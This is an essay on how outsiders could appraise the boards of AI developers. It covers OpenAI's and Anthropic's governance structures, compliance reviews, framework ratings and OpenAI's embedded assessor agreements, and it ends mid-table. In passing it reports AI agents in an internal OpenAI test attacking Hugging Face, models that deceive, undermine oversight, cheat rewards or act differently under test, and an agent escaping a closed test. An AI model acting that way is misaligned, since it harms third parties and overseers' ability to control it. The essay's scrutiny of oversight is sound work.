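American charities state their mission in a yearly tax filing. In its filings for 2022 and 2023, OpenAI said it aimed to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its filing for 2024, made in late 2025, gave the mission as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", dropping both "safely" and the reference to financial return. An article in The Conversation takes the change as a sign that profit had become a higher priority. It argues that holding either board accountable for safety will be hard when neither mission mentions safety.

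OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles from 2018, already gave the mission in nearly the same words as the new version, so the company may have changed the tax form to match it. The missing word could still matter, since paragraph 8 requires directors to consider only the mission when they decide about safety. A director who wanted to release a risky model could argue that delay would deprive humanity of its benefits, and a colleague could have answered that more quickly under the old wording.

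Neither version is much use for an appraisal, because no reviewer could say whether OpenAI had benefited all of humanity in 2026, or done it safely enough. In its Charter, OpenAI makes a more specific promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. OpenAI might never have to keep that promise, but a reviewer could ask whether the directors have a plan for keeping it, including who would decide that another project was close enough.

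### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

No nonprofit controls Anthropic, and it has never signed an agreement like California's. It began as a company in 2021 and later created a separate trust to choose some of its directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a search of about a year. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so the trust has the same weakness as a self-perpetuating board.

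The trust holds a special Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. It gained that power in stages, starting with a single seat. It can't dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* To remove him, the trustees would have to persuade the directors they had elected, or replace them with others who agreed.

The founders also have a large say. Before Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), the company gave them a single Class F share. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, that share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, however many shares the public buys, and each founder gets one vote on how to use it. The share counts in elections for the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. When the founders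 agree, they can therefore outvote the ordinary shareholders who put up a record $81.3 billion in the listing.

Anthropic also created Class E shares, which give other employees votes on a few special matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a review of the prospectus, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, Anthropic's share structure formalizes something like the power that OpenAI's staff used in 2023 by threatening to leave.

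The terms described in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) included an override from the start. A large enough majority of stockholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, and the required majority would rise over time. The trustees could also agree on changes with the stockholders or, until the trust was able to elect a majority of the board, with the directors.

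Critics can fairly question the trust's independence if the people it restrains can rewrite its powers. Anthropic answered in 2023 that stockholders needed a failsafe against trustees who misused their position, and that the arrangement was a modest experiment. In its 2026 filing, it defended its provisions for a future without the Class T share as a way to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. It justified the founders' votes by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

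The failsafe argument is somewhat persuasive, because trustees with unlimited power and no stake in the company could do a lot of damage. It would be more persuasive if the people who held the override had less to gain from using it. The founders each own shares worth many billions of dollars, although The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that they have pledged to give away 80% of their equity.

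Mowshowitz also complains that the trust looks like a body for good governance and not for AI safety. Anthropic's description of the trustees suggests otherwise, but a list of qualifications doesn't show how they spend their time. A reviewer could ask when the trustees last questioned a director about a particular model, and what they did with the answer. The board also has a safety and risk committee. According to The Standard, its members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither is an AI researcher, so they would depend heavily on what the staff told them.

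Anthropic's directors also have a looser written duty than OpenAI's. They must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its public purpose. Anthropic warns investors that this may lead it to delay or abandon profitable work, but almost any decision about a release could count as balanced. OpenAI's directors must not consider financial interests at all when they decide about safety. Anthropic's advantage is that people without a financial stake choose most of its directors.

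Delaware law lets only stockholders sue to enforce the balancing duty, so someone harmed by an Anthropic model can't do so unless they own stock. At a listed company, the stockholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. The listing therefore made suing much easier, though investors are more likely to complain about too little profit than too little caution.

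The terms will change again once most of the founders have left and their special share has lapsed. The board will then divide into three groups with three-year terms. The Standard notes that companies once used this structure to fend off hostile takeovers. It would also slow down shareholders who wanted to remove directors for good reasons.

OpenAI may face similar questions soon. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that the company hopes to go public in 2027. OpenAI's nonprofit must approve any new shares that carry votes for directors, and it must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to weaken its own rights. An outsider could use the prospectus to check compliance with both requirements.

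### Boards that answer to owners

Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, whose founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a majority of the votes. DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, until Google ended the talks in 2021. A reviewer would have to appraise Alphabet's board, which oversees a search engine, an advertising business and a video site as well as an AI laboratory.

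Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so he can defeat any proposal that other shareholders put to the annual meeting. The Straits Times reports that Meta for years resisted shareholder proposals on children's safety, then agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims about it. The shareholders' warnings were on record long before the settlement, and a reviewer could have asked the directors what they did about each one.

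xAI registered as a public benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023 and gave up that status the following year. It became part of Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, in early 2026, and SpaceX's listing that June left power concentrated in his hands. A public purpose that the owner can drop after a year is a poor basis for judging directors in the third.

Fan and Nguyen propose a law requiring every AI start-up to have a safety committee on its board. An outside reviewer would then have named directors to question and minutes to read, even if the company had promised nothing else. But at a company with one dominant shareholder, the committee's members would know that he could replace them at the next election, so the reviewer would have to ask whether they had ever opposed him.

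## Outside reviews of AI developers so far

Most outside reviewers of AI developers test models. They may find that a model can plan a cyberattack or deceive its users, but never learn whether the directors read the results before the company released the model.

Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models. For GPT-5, it arranged tests of whether the model could work alone for long periods, deceive people, undermine oversight, plan laboratory work or attack computer systems. The outside teams used their own methods.

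Other reviewers test safeguards, the measures meant to stop a dangerous model from doing harm. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recently worked with OpenAI to stress-test the systems that monitor OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) covers tests of capabilities and safeguards, and notes that many earlier evaluations treated a model like a chatbot answering a user.

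Apollo Research (2026) argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* that testing a finished model just before its release misses a lot. A model can do damage inside the company months earlier. How dangerous it is also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether monitoring covers every use of the model, and a model may behave better when it notices a test. Apollo Research tests models for a living and wants to work inside AI companies, so it stands to benefit if this argument is accepted. But the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 supports the argument, because the agents responsible were running in one of OpenAI's internal tests.

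Reviews of the developer's own conduct are much rarer:

| What the outsider judges | Typical question | Example | What it reveals about the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model | Can it attack a computer network? | The outside tests of GPT-5 | Almost nothing |
| Safeguards | Would the monitoring catch a model that misbehaves? | METR's stress test | Almost nothing |
| Compliance with the developer's own procedures | Did staff run every test that the safety framework requires? | The reviews that Anthropic has promised | Whether directors did the jobs that the framework gives them |
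| The board | Did the directors decide well, given what they knew? | WilmerHale's review of Sam Altman's dismissal | A lot in principle, though WilmerHale examined one episode and OpenAI published only a summary |

A director could still learn something from a model test. If outside testers report in March that a model can break into networks and the company releases it in April, someone can ask what the board did in between, though that isn't usually the testers' job.

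### Compliance reviews

A compliance review comes closer to an appraisal of the board, because the reviewer compares what people at the company did with promises it made earlier in its safety framework. Twelve companies had published such frameworks by May 2025, but outsiders and many insiders had little means of knowing whether staff followed them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how an outsider could find out.

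They separate compliance, or whether a developer follows its framework, from adequacy, or whether the framework would keep people safe if everyone followed it. A developer that promised to test each new model for ten minutes, and did so, would pass a compliance review, but passing would be a poor reason to trust the model.

The paper offers three versions of the review, and a developer could mix them:

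| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and specialists |
| Evidence | Organisation charts, board minutes and public statements | Internal procedures and reports too, with staff interviews | Daily operations and technical systems too |
| Method | Grade the framework's own wording | Turn it into a short list of checks | Turn it into a full list of checks |
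| What outsiders learn | That a review took place | The overall result, with a private summary for key stakeholders | A summary, with private details for key stakeholders |
| If the developer fell short | Nothing waits | Some actions wait until it complies in a few key areas | Some actions wait until it complies in the key areas |
| Timing | When the developer chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

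Homewood and colleagues rate the Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) highly on risk management, compliance work, reputation and handling confidential information, but low on knowledge of frontier AI. Evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research know the models well but have never done a compliance review. One suggestion is therefore to hire one firm of each kind, although each can then blame the other for whatever they missed.

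The paper also recommends choosing a reviewer that doesn't sell the developer anything else, including model evaluations. This makes it hard to hire an evaluation firm, because the best ones already work with the large developers. METR, one of the institutions behind the paper, might get some of the review work. Few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models anyway, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

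Law firms are good at interviews, and legal privilege can protect their findings from disclosure. A developer may see that protection as an advantage, but it is a drawback for outsiders who want to read the findings.

Even the cheapest version of the review includes board minutes. If a framework requires management to tell the directors about a dangerous test result before a release, the minutes and board papers should show whether it did. But the paper mostly treats the board as a reader of the review. The directors get a detailed report so that they can fix what went wrong, and a body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could get one too, but nobody assesses what they do with it.

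A review based on meeting minutes alone is weak, because minutes show how the company says it governs itself. To find out whether staff skip a test when a deadline is close, a reviewer needs test logs, emails, interviews and some time watching people work. Each of these exposes more of the company's secrets.

### Turning a promise into checks

Safety frameworks contain many statements that a company could hardly violate. In its 2025 framework, Anthropic said it "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions about a model's capabilities. It would comply even if it consulted no experts. Homewood and colleagues propose that the company state the conditions under which it must consult them.

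They also show how a reviewer could break a broad promise into smaller checks. Suppose a developer undertakes to keep its safety case accurate after it releases a model. (A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough.) In the paper's invented example there are five checks:

- two named people monitor the safety case
- the engineer on call has a procedure for reporting incidents upwards
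- product managers have a system for sorting users' complaints
- staff review the possible threats every quarter
- staff meet about the safety case after each release

The reviewer answers yes or no to each of the five questions. This is much better than asking whether the safety case is "accurate", and it gives the company something specific to fix. But if the people at the meetings don't know much, all five answers can be yes even though the safety case is wrong.

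Reviewers often test a random sample of checks to save time. If a company has skipped one of five checks and the reviewer tests two, the reviewer has a 60% chance of missing the failure. For an especially important promise, it would be better to test all five.

Another method is to grade how well developed a process is, from 1 to 5. If a company has promised to forecast when models will become dangerous, it gets a 1 for making few or no forecasts. It gets a 3, which is often the target, for having a written process that it follows consistently and uses in management decisions. Grades like these suit habits that improve slowly, rather than single events such as whether the board saw a particular warning in June.

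### Benefits and costs

The main argument for compliance reviews is that people are more careful when they expect someone to check their work, and Homewood and colleagues cite auditing research that supports this. Staff may also tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior managers. A developer that can see its rivals keeping their promises has less reason to rush. Some companies also need this information because their frameworks define acceptable risk partly by what competitors have released.

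All of this is plausible, but the research comes from ordinary audits, where the auditor applies settled rules. A reviewer of an AI developer would often have to work out what a rule means before applying it.

Security is the objection that developers are most likely to raise. A reviewer could leak a model's design or a list of weaknesses in the company's defences. The paper cites a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. That is about 12 a year across many firms, and the count apparently includes suppliers of all sorts, so it doesn't show that reviewers are especially dangerous. Banks already let outsiders inspect their security, and AI developers can limit the risk by logging every file a reviewer opens or keeping the files in a locked room.

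Reviews also take up managers' and lawyers' time, and part of that time is the same however small the company is. A company can save money by doing an internal review first and fixing what it finds. But this also gives staff a chance to tidy up the records, so the outside reviewer should ask for the internal report and its date.

As with reviews of nonprofit boards, a reviewer may be too kind to a client and staff may be afraid to talk. Staff at an AI developer may also keep quiet because they own shares. The company's lawyers may also be cautious, because a report showing that the company knew about a danger and did nothing could help someone sue it.

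Anthropic and G42, a company based in Abu Dhabi, were the first two developers to promise a compliance review. Anthropic promised to commission a third party roughly once a year to check whether it had followed its safety framework's procedures. Compared with other promises in safety frameworks, this one is relatively easy for an outsider to judge, because they only need to check whether a review took place each year. However, the word "roughly" allows some delay, and Anthropic could pass a procedural review even if it made a bad decision, as long as it followed every step.

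Anthropic replaced that framework in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the new version dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Anyone checking the promise of a yearly review would therefore need the wording in force each year and a dated report that names the reviewer. Withdrawing a promise in a later version doesn't settle whether the company kept it while it was in force.

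### Rating the frameworks

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, instead graded developers' safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each of the 780 scores comes with the passage it was based on, the reasoning behind it and a suggested improvement, so a company that disagrees can say exactly where.

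The scores were low. Anthropic came top with 34% and Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice found anywhere among the twelve would have scored 54%:

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best of the twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Governance of risk | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risk | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

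Governance, the part that bears on directors, covers decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency. It also has the largest gap, 55 percentage points, between what companies had promised and what at least one competitor had promised. Companies can close that gap without a scientific breakthrough. They can copy the way banks set up audit committees, whereas they may have to invent a way to measure whether a model would escape human control.

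Some of the individual scores are worse than the totals suggest. The median score on having an executive in charge of risk was 0%. Anthropic got 75%, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft each got 25% for mentioning a related role. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on involving internal auditors. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most relied on words like "severe" that have no measurable meaning. Stelling and colleagues also found that it was often unclear who had final authority over decisions such as a pause. That is a serious omission for anyone appraising a board, because the directors can say the decision belonged to management.

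SaferAI lists several limits of scoring documents. A written commitment may not match what people do. The criteria record whether a commitment is present, and another reviewer might read the same passage more generously. A developer with an excellent framework that nobody reads would score higher than one with a careful safety team and a short, vague framework. The higher-scoring developer would also be easier to hold to account, because a reviewer could show which of its commitments it broke.

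I wouldn't use a score of 34% to decide whether a company is safe. The ratings are more useful for finding promises too vague to check. They also show why a developer should publish its reasons when it changes a framework. SaferAI found that some companies had weakened commitments without clearly explaining why, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the companies had learned something or had just found the old wording inconvenient.

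Anthropic's score is for a framework it has since replaced. OpenAI's framework had reportedly not changed by September 2026, so its score would still have been current then. To compare the companies now, someone would need to grade the new frameworks against the same 65 criteria. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is not a substitute, because its 33 indicators cover much more than frameworks.

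The wording of developers' frameworks increasingly has legal consequences. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. Fining a company for breaking its own rules gives it a good reason to follow them, but also to write rules that it can't break. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation in California.

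### OpenAI's embedded assessors

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator with continuing access to a developer's internal models, systems or staff. In September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as an employee. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, which evaluate AI models, and Goodfire, which studies how models work internally.

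| | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff | Two reports, subject to redactions |
| Goodfire | Study models from the inside during training, to find and fix faults | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Some findings as the work proceeds, though OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |
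| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including anything its tests missed | Versions of the model from that run, with records of what it did and what the monitors caught | OpenAI says that assessors can publish once it has redacted confidential information |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and selected tests | A report that Transluce controls, subject to redactions and with nothing on internal-only models |

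Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model gets rewards for good results and sometimes learns to cheat to get them. METR can choose what to look for within the one run. It also agreed in principle to examine OpenAI's monitoring again, but the two organizations had not settled the scope.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions: whether training rewards a model for undermining control, whether tests can provoke it to try, whether it has tried during internal use, and whether its reasoning would reveal the attempt. Testing the finished model could not answer the third question, which concerns what has already happened inside the company.

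Goodfire's work looks more like a service to OpenAI than a review of it. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls it something close to contract work. He also relays a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Better tools for finding faults in training are valuable whoever pays for them, but the other three are better sources for an independent verdict on OpenAI.

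Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI pays for computing and provides the equipment and desks. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and can screen for security risks and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions.

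That last term is valuable because the public will know if OpenAI refuses, say, eight requests out of ten. Apollo Research has a similar right to explain the limits of its work. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unflattering. OpenAI has made the same commitment about the data it supplies, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

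The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a bigger problem. After the Hugging Face attack, the public has good reason to worry about the company's unreleased models. Under these terms, Transluce could find something alarming in one of them and have to leave it out of the public report.

Transluce's full findings go to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, and Transluce can also bring the committee disputes about access. This is the closest the scheme comes to the directors, and it could be useful later. Once the committee has a dated, unredacted report, its members can't say they weren't told, and a reviewer could trace each finding to what they did about it.

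None of the four has that job. Mowshowitz points out that none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments either. Their agreements cover models and safeguards, which outsiders were already testing, though with much less access.

### The complaints about access

Altman had promised "employee-like access". Transluce says plainly that what it has is not comparable to that, so on the wording of the promise the critics are right. METR had also explained in October what it wanted. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes it as saying that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's first assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, as the article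 discloses.)

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, where staff message each other. She thinks employees matter because they point out what a reviewer has missed.

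The missing messages would be very important for finding out who heard about the warnings before the Hugging Face attack and who decided to continue the tests.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told the broadcaster that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list and can get formal statements from OpenAI about things they have heard informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

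The earlier investigation of the Hugging Face attack was much smaller. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI, or at most 18 working days between them. They had so much material that they gave a lot of the analysis to AI agents, whose output was often wrong or overconfident, according to Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three. Apollo Research's six people will put in about 500 working days if they work full time for four months. OpenAI and Transluce also intend to follow the pilot with about eight weeks of broader access in early 2027.

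A lack of standards explains why the four agreements differ, but not why OpenAI promised employee-level access in September and offered less in November. Security is a better excuse for that change, since an outsider who can read every message could also leak them, and a company whose agents have just attacked another company may sensibly want fewer people near its systems. But OpenAI could still let assessors read the messages while limiting copying.

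The rules about staff seem harder to defend. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo Research, its assessors must tell OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. OpenAI would therefore hear about the contact before an employee could discuss a complaint about a manager. If an employee tells Apollo Research something important, it can publish that only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it another way. Apollo Research can at least say publicly when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

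Employees had reason to be nervous. That autumn, OpenAI had fired safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, apparently for sharing information improperly while working with outsiders. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other bodies, the three said they had followed the norms of the time and that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They also denied being the source of a leak to The Information.

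Outsiders can't tell from this whether OpenAI had good grounds, but that may not matter much for the assessors. Someone deciding whether to tell Apollo Research about a hidden problem will remember that three people who worked closely with outside experts lost their jobs, and may decide before hearing both sides.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this was one of seven principles the company published in September. The delay is right for a security hole, because criminals could use the details. If assessors find that the directors never discussed a warning, criminals have nothing to exploit, and the delay mainly gives the company time to prepare its answer.

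Anthropic's scheme deserves the same scrutiny as OpenAI's. Anthropic made its pledge first and also used an employee's access as the standard, so the terms to check are the ones disputed here: who picks the staff, whether assessors can read internal messages, and whether they can publish results on unreleased models. A developer that let its assessors check whether it had followed its own framework would go beyond all four of OpenAI's agreements in that respect.

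### Audits that others ask for

Altman's promise was voluntary, and OpenAI could decide by itself how much of it to deliver. Some newer arrangements come from governments.

In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It therefore mentions directors, which the agreements with OpenAI's assessors barely do. But an auditor checking a company's controls might report only whether the committee exists and how often it meets. The accord is also voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

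OpenAI says its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord, which ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes as a promise of independent assessments of its safety controls. The embedded assessments may well do so, but they probably shouldn't be treated as the audit itself, because an auditor normally examines all the important controls, whereas these assessors have agreed to study particular models, tests and training runs.

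Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires annual independent audits from 2028. That gives developers and auditors time to prepare, though it is a long wait in this industry. Developers will no longer be able to choose whether to be reviewed, which is the weakness of voluntary reviews. How much the audits reveal about a board will depend on whether auditors have to read the board's papers as well as the safety team's.

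California's public registry of auditors could help developers find competent reviewers in a field with few candidates. But being listed doesn't make an auditor independent of the client who pays, and the same is true of the British directory of accredited board reviewers.

California also sued OpenAI in November 2026. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". According to ITPro, he blamed an internal culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The court has not yet tested those claims. If the case goes ahead, the state's lawyers will be able to demand emails and minutes that OpenAI's assessors have no right to see, and to question directors under oath about when they first heard of the incidents.

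## What an appraisal of an AI developer's board would need

A lawsuit is a slow way to find out what directors knew. California may not get to question OpenAI's directors for years, and the directors of other AI developers may never face such questions. An outside appraiser could ask every board these questions each year. Various people have called for the conditions such an appraisal would need, but usually one or two at a time and seldom with directors in mind.

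### Goals the board can't quietly rewrite

Before each year starts, the board would send an outside body its safety goals and the internal policies behind them. Nobody seems to have proposed exactly this for an AI developer's directors, though the European Union's code already asks signatories to send their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office. These frameworks mostly cover what staff do with models, so the directors would need to add goals of their own. For example, staff might have to tell the safety committee within 24 hours if an AI agent escapes from a closed test, and the committee might then have three days to decide whether testing can continue.

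The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened the state's lawsuit, alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" while it pressed on with risky tests. To check this, outsiders would need to know what the policies required at the time, so dated copies are worth including.

Some goals will be obsolete within months, but the board can change them if it logs the date and the reason. A more serious problem is that directors who expect this check may adopt fewer policies. The outside body could discourage this by publishing the subjects on which a board has no goal. Few directors would want the public to know that they had no rule on when staff must report an escape. Lodging the documents costs almost nothing, so there is little reason not to require it.

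### Reviewers the board doesn't choose

Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, told the Swiss broadcaster SRF that AI companies should admit independent auditors to test their systems and check whether the companies do what they claim (*Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*). An auditor isn't very independent if the directors hire it, as OpenAI's new directors hired WilmerHale. It is harder to say who should choose the auditor instead.

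Reviewers would be chosen more fairly if several bodies, such as a regulator, an insurer and a scientific academy, agreed on a list of qualified people and drew names from it by lot. California's attorney general already has legal rights over OpenAI, but he is now suing both the company and the nonprofit that controls it, so the directors would treat any reviewer he picked as working against them. Rival developers understand the work, but they would also want to see one another's board papers.

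Toner's more recent remarks support spreading the choice in this way. Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026) reports on her November 2026 interview with Decoder, a podcast from the technology site The Verge. She said she would of course vote to dismiss Altman again. She also said that if hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy, things are in pretty bad shape, and she argued for structures that involve more people with more perspectives. Toner has a reason to defend her own vote, but her argument holds whether or not she was right about Altman. It also applies to a scheme that depends on one honest reviewer.

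The main difficulty is finding people who know frontier AI and have no ties to the companies. Paul Christiano has had roles at both OpenAI and Anthropic, which isn't very unusual in the field. Inspectors from other industries could fill some of the places. David Robinson, who resigned after three and a half years at OpenAI, wants AI companies to have the kind of backups that keep one tired mechanic from causing a disaster at an airport or nuclear plant (WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026)). An aviation inspector could ask the directors what their backups are without knowing how to train a model.

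### Papers, minutes and staff records

Toner told SRF that OpenAI's old board lost trust in Altman because it wasn't getting the information it needed to do its job. If so, a reviewer who read only the board's papers in 2023 would have known as little as the directors did. Reviewers therefore also need the staff's own records, to compare what employees knew with what reached the board.

Reviewers also need to talk to people, since some warnings never get into the minutes. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* cites five people familiar with the matter, who said that staff had raised concerns about weak security with OpenAI's leaders and board, in some cases before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Some staff came to think that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and is one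 of the most targeted organisations in the world. A reviewer could ask the employees when they raised their concerns and then ask each director what happened next.

Developers can fairly object that admitting outside appraisers is a security risk. In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room, and a company that has just been through that will be reluctant to let outsiders in. But board minutes contain little information about how to build a model.

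The legal objection is harder to answer. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm from its chatbot when California filed its case, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Anything a director tells a reviewer could be disclosed in one of those cases, so the company's lawyers would advise directors to say very little. A legislature could protect reviewers' interview notes without protecting the minutes and emails, which courts can demand anyway. Without some such protection, reviewers should expect good access to documents but uninformative interviews.

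### Protecting staff who talk

In June 2024, current and former OpenAI employees published a letter complaining that people who wanted to speak up lacked whistleblower protections. NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry* quotes their view that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" weren't enough to overcome AI companies' financial incentives to avoid oversight.

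OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026 made their concern look more reasonable. Tomek Korbak says that OpenAI told him, with nothing in writing, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. His post, which appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), adds that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI said that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), and denied that safety concerns had anything to do with the firings. It also said it agreed with their recommendations, which included open dialogue between its safety researchers and outsiders.

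Whoever is right, an employee who wants to help a reviewer has no way of knowing where the line is. Three rules would help:

- Before a review starts, the developer tells staff in writing what they may show the reviewers.
- The reviewers interview everyone on the relevant teams.
- For a year afterwards, the developer gives the outside body written reasons before it dismisses anyone on those teams.

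These rules cover only what staff give the reviewers, and the outside body couldn't block a dismissal. It could only report that the reasons looked unconvincing. Those limits should address the objection a company might raise, that someone who had leaked secrets could hide behind the rules. They also make the rules weak protection for someone about to lose a very well-paid job, though better than a conversation with nothing in writing.

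### Publishing the verdict

OpenAI can withhold material from its new outside assessors' reports to protect security or intellectual property (Inc. Russia, 2026). The intellectual property exception is much too broad for an appraisal of directors, because almost any document inside an AI company contains some intellectual property.

A narrower rule would allow the removal only of details that would help someone attack a computer system, build a weapon or copy a model, or that would identify an employee. The developer could propose the cuts, and a security expert whom it didn't choose could decide on them within ten days. The report would give the number of cuts and the reason for each.

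Suppose the reviewers find that staff warned the safety committee about a flaw in the testing software on 3 June, and that the committee first discussed it on 10 July. The report can give both dates without describing the flaw, and readers will still have what they need to judge the committee.

Directors who expect the appraisal to be published may put less in their minutes. Scoring missing evidence as zero discourages this but can't entirely prevent it. Publication still seems worth the lost detail, because a secret report on OpenAI's directors would go mostly to the directors themselves.

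### Someone who can act on it

An appraisal would need to reach the people who could replace a bad board, and they differ from company to company. At Anthropic the obvious recipient is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. At OpenAI it is the Foundation, but the two boards overlap and California is suing the Foundation as well. At Meta it is Mark Zuckerberg, and sending him a report on his own board would achieve very little.

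The report should go on the same day to the body inside the company's structure that can remove directors and to an outside regulator. The inside body should have promised beforehand to publish a reply within a fixed time. If nobody inside the company could plausibly act on the report, the regulator and the public are the only useful audience, and the right to publish becomes the most important of the conditions.

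### How often to review

British charities and listed companies commonly have an outside review every three years. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra 13 months later, in September 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra was out by 19 November, according to Zvi in *AI #195*. On a three-year schedule, a board reviewed when GPT-5 came out would not have another outside review until August 2028.

If failures are equally likely at any time, the average failure waits 18 months for a three-yearly review and six months for an annual one. The first of those is longer than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. An annual review is therefore the least that makes sense, but even six months is a long time to wait after something serious. Particular events could trigger extra reviews:

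| When reviewers come | Main advantage | Main weakness |
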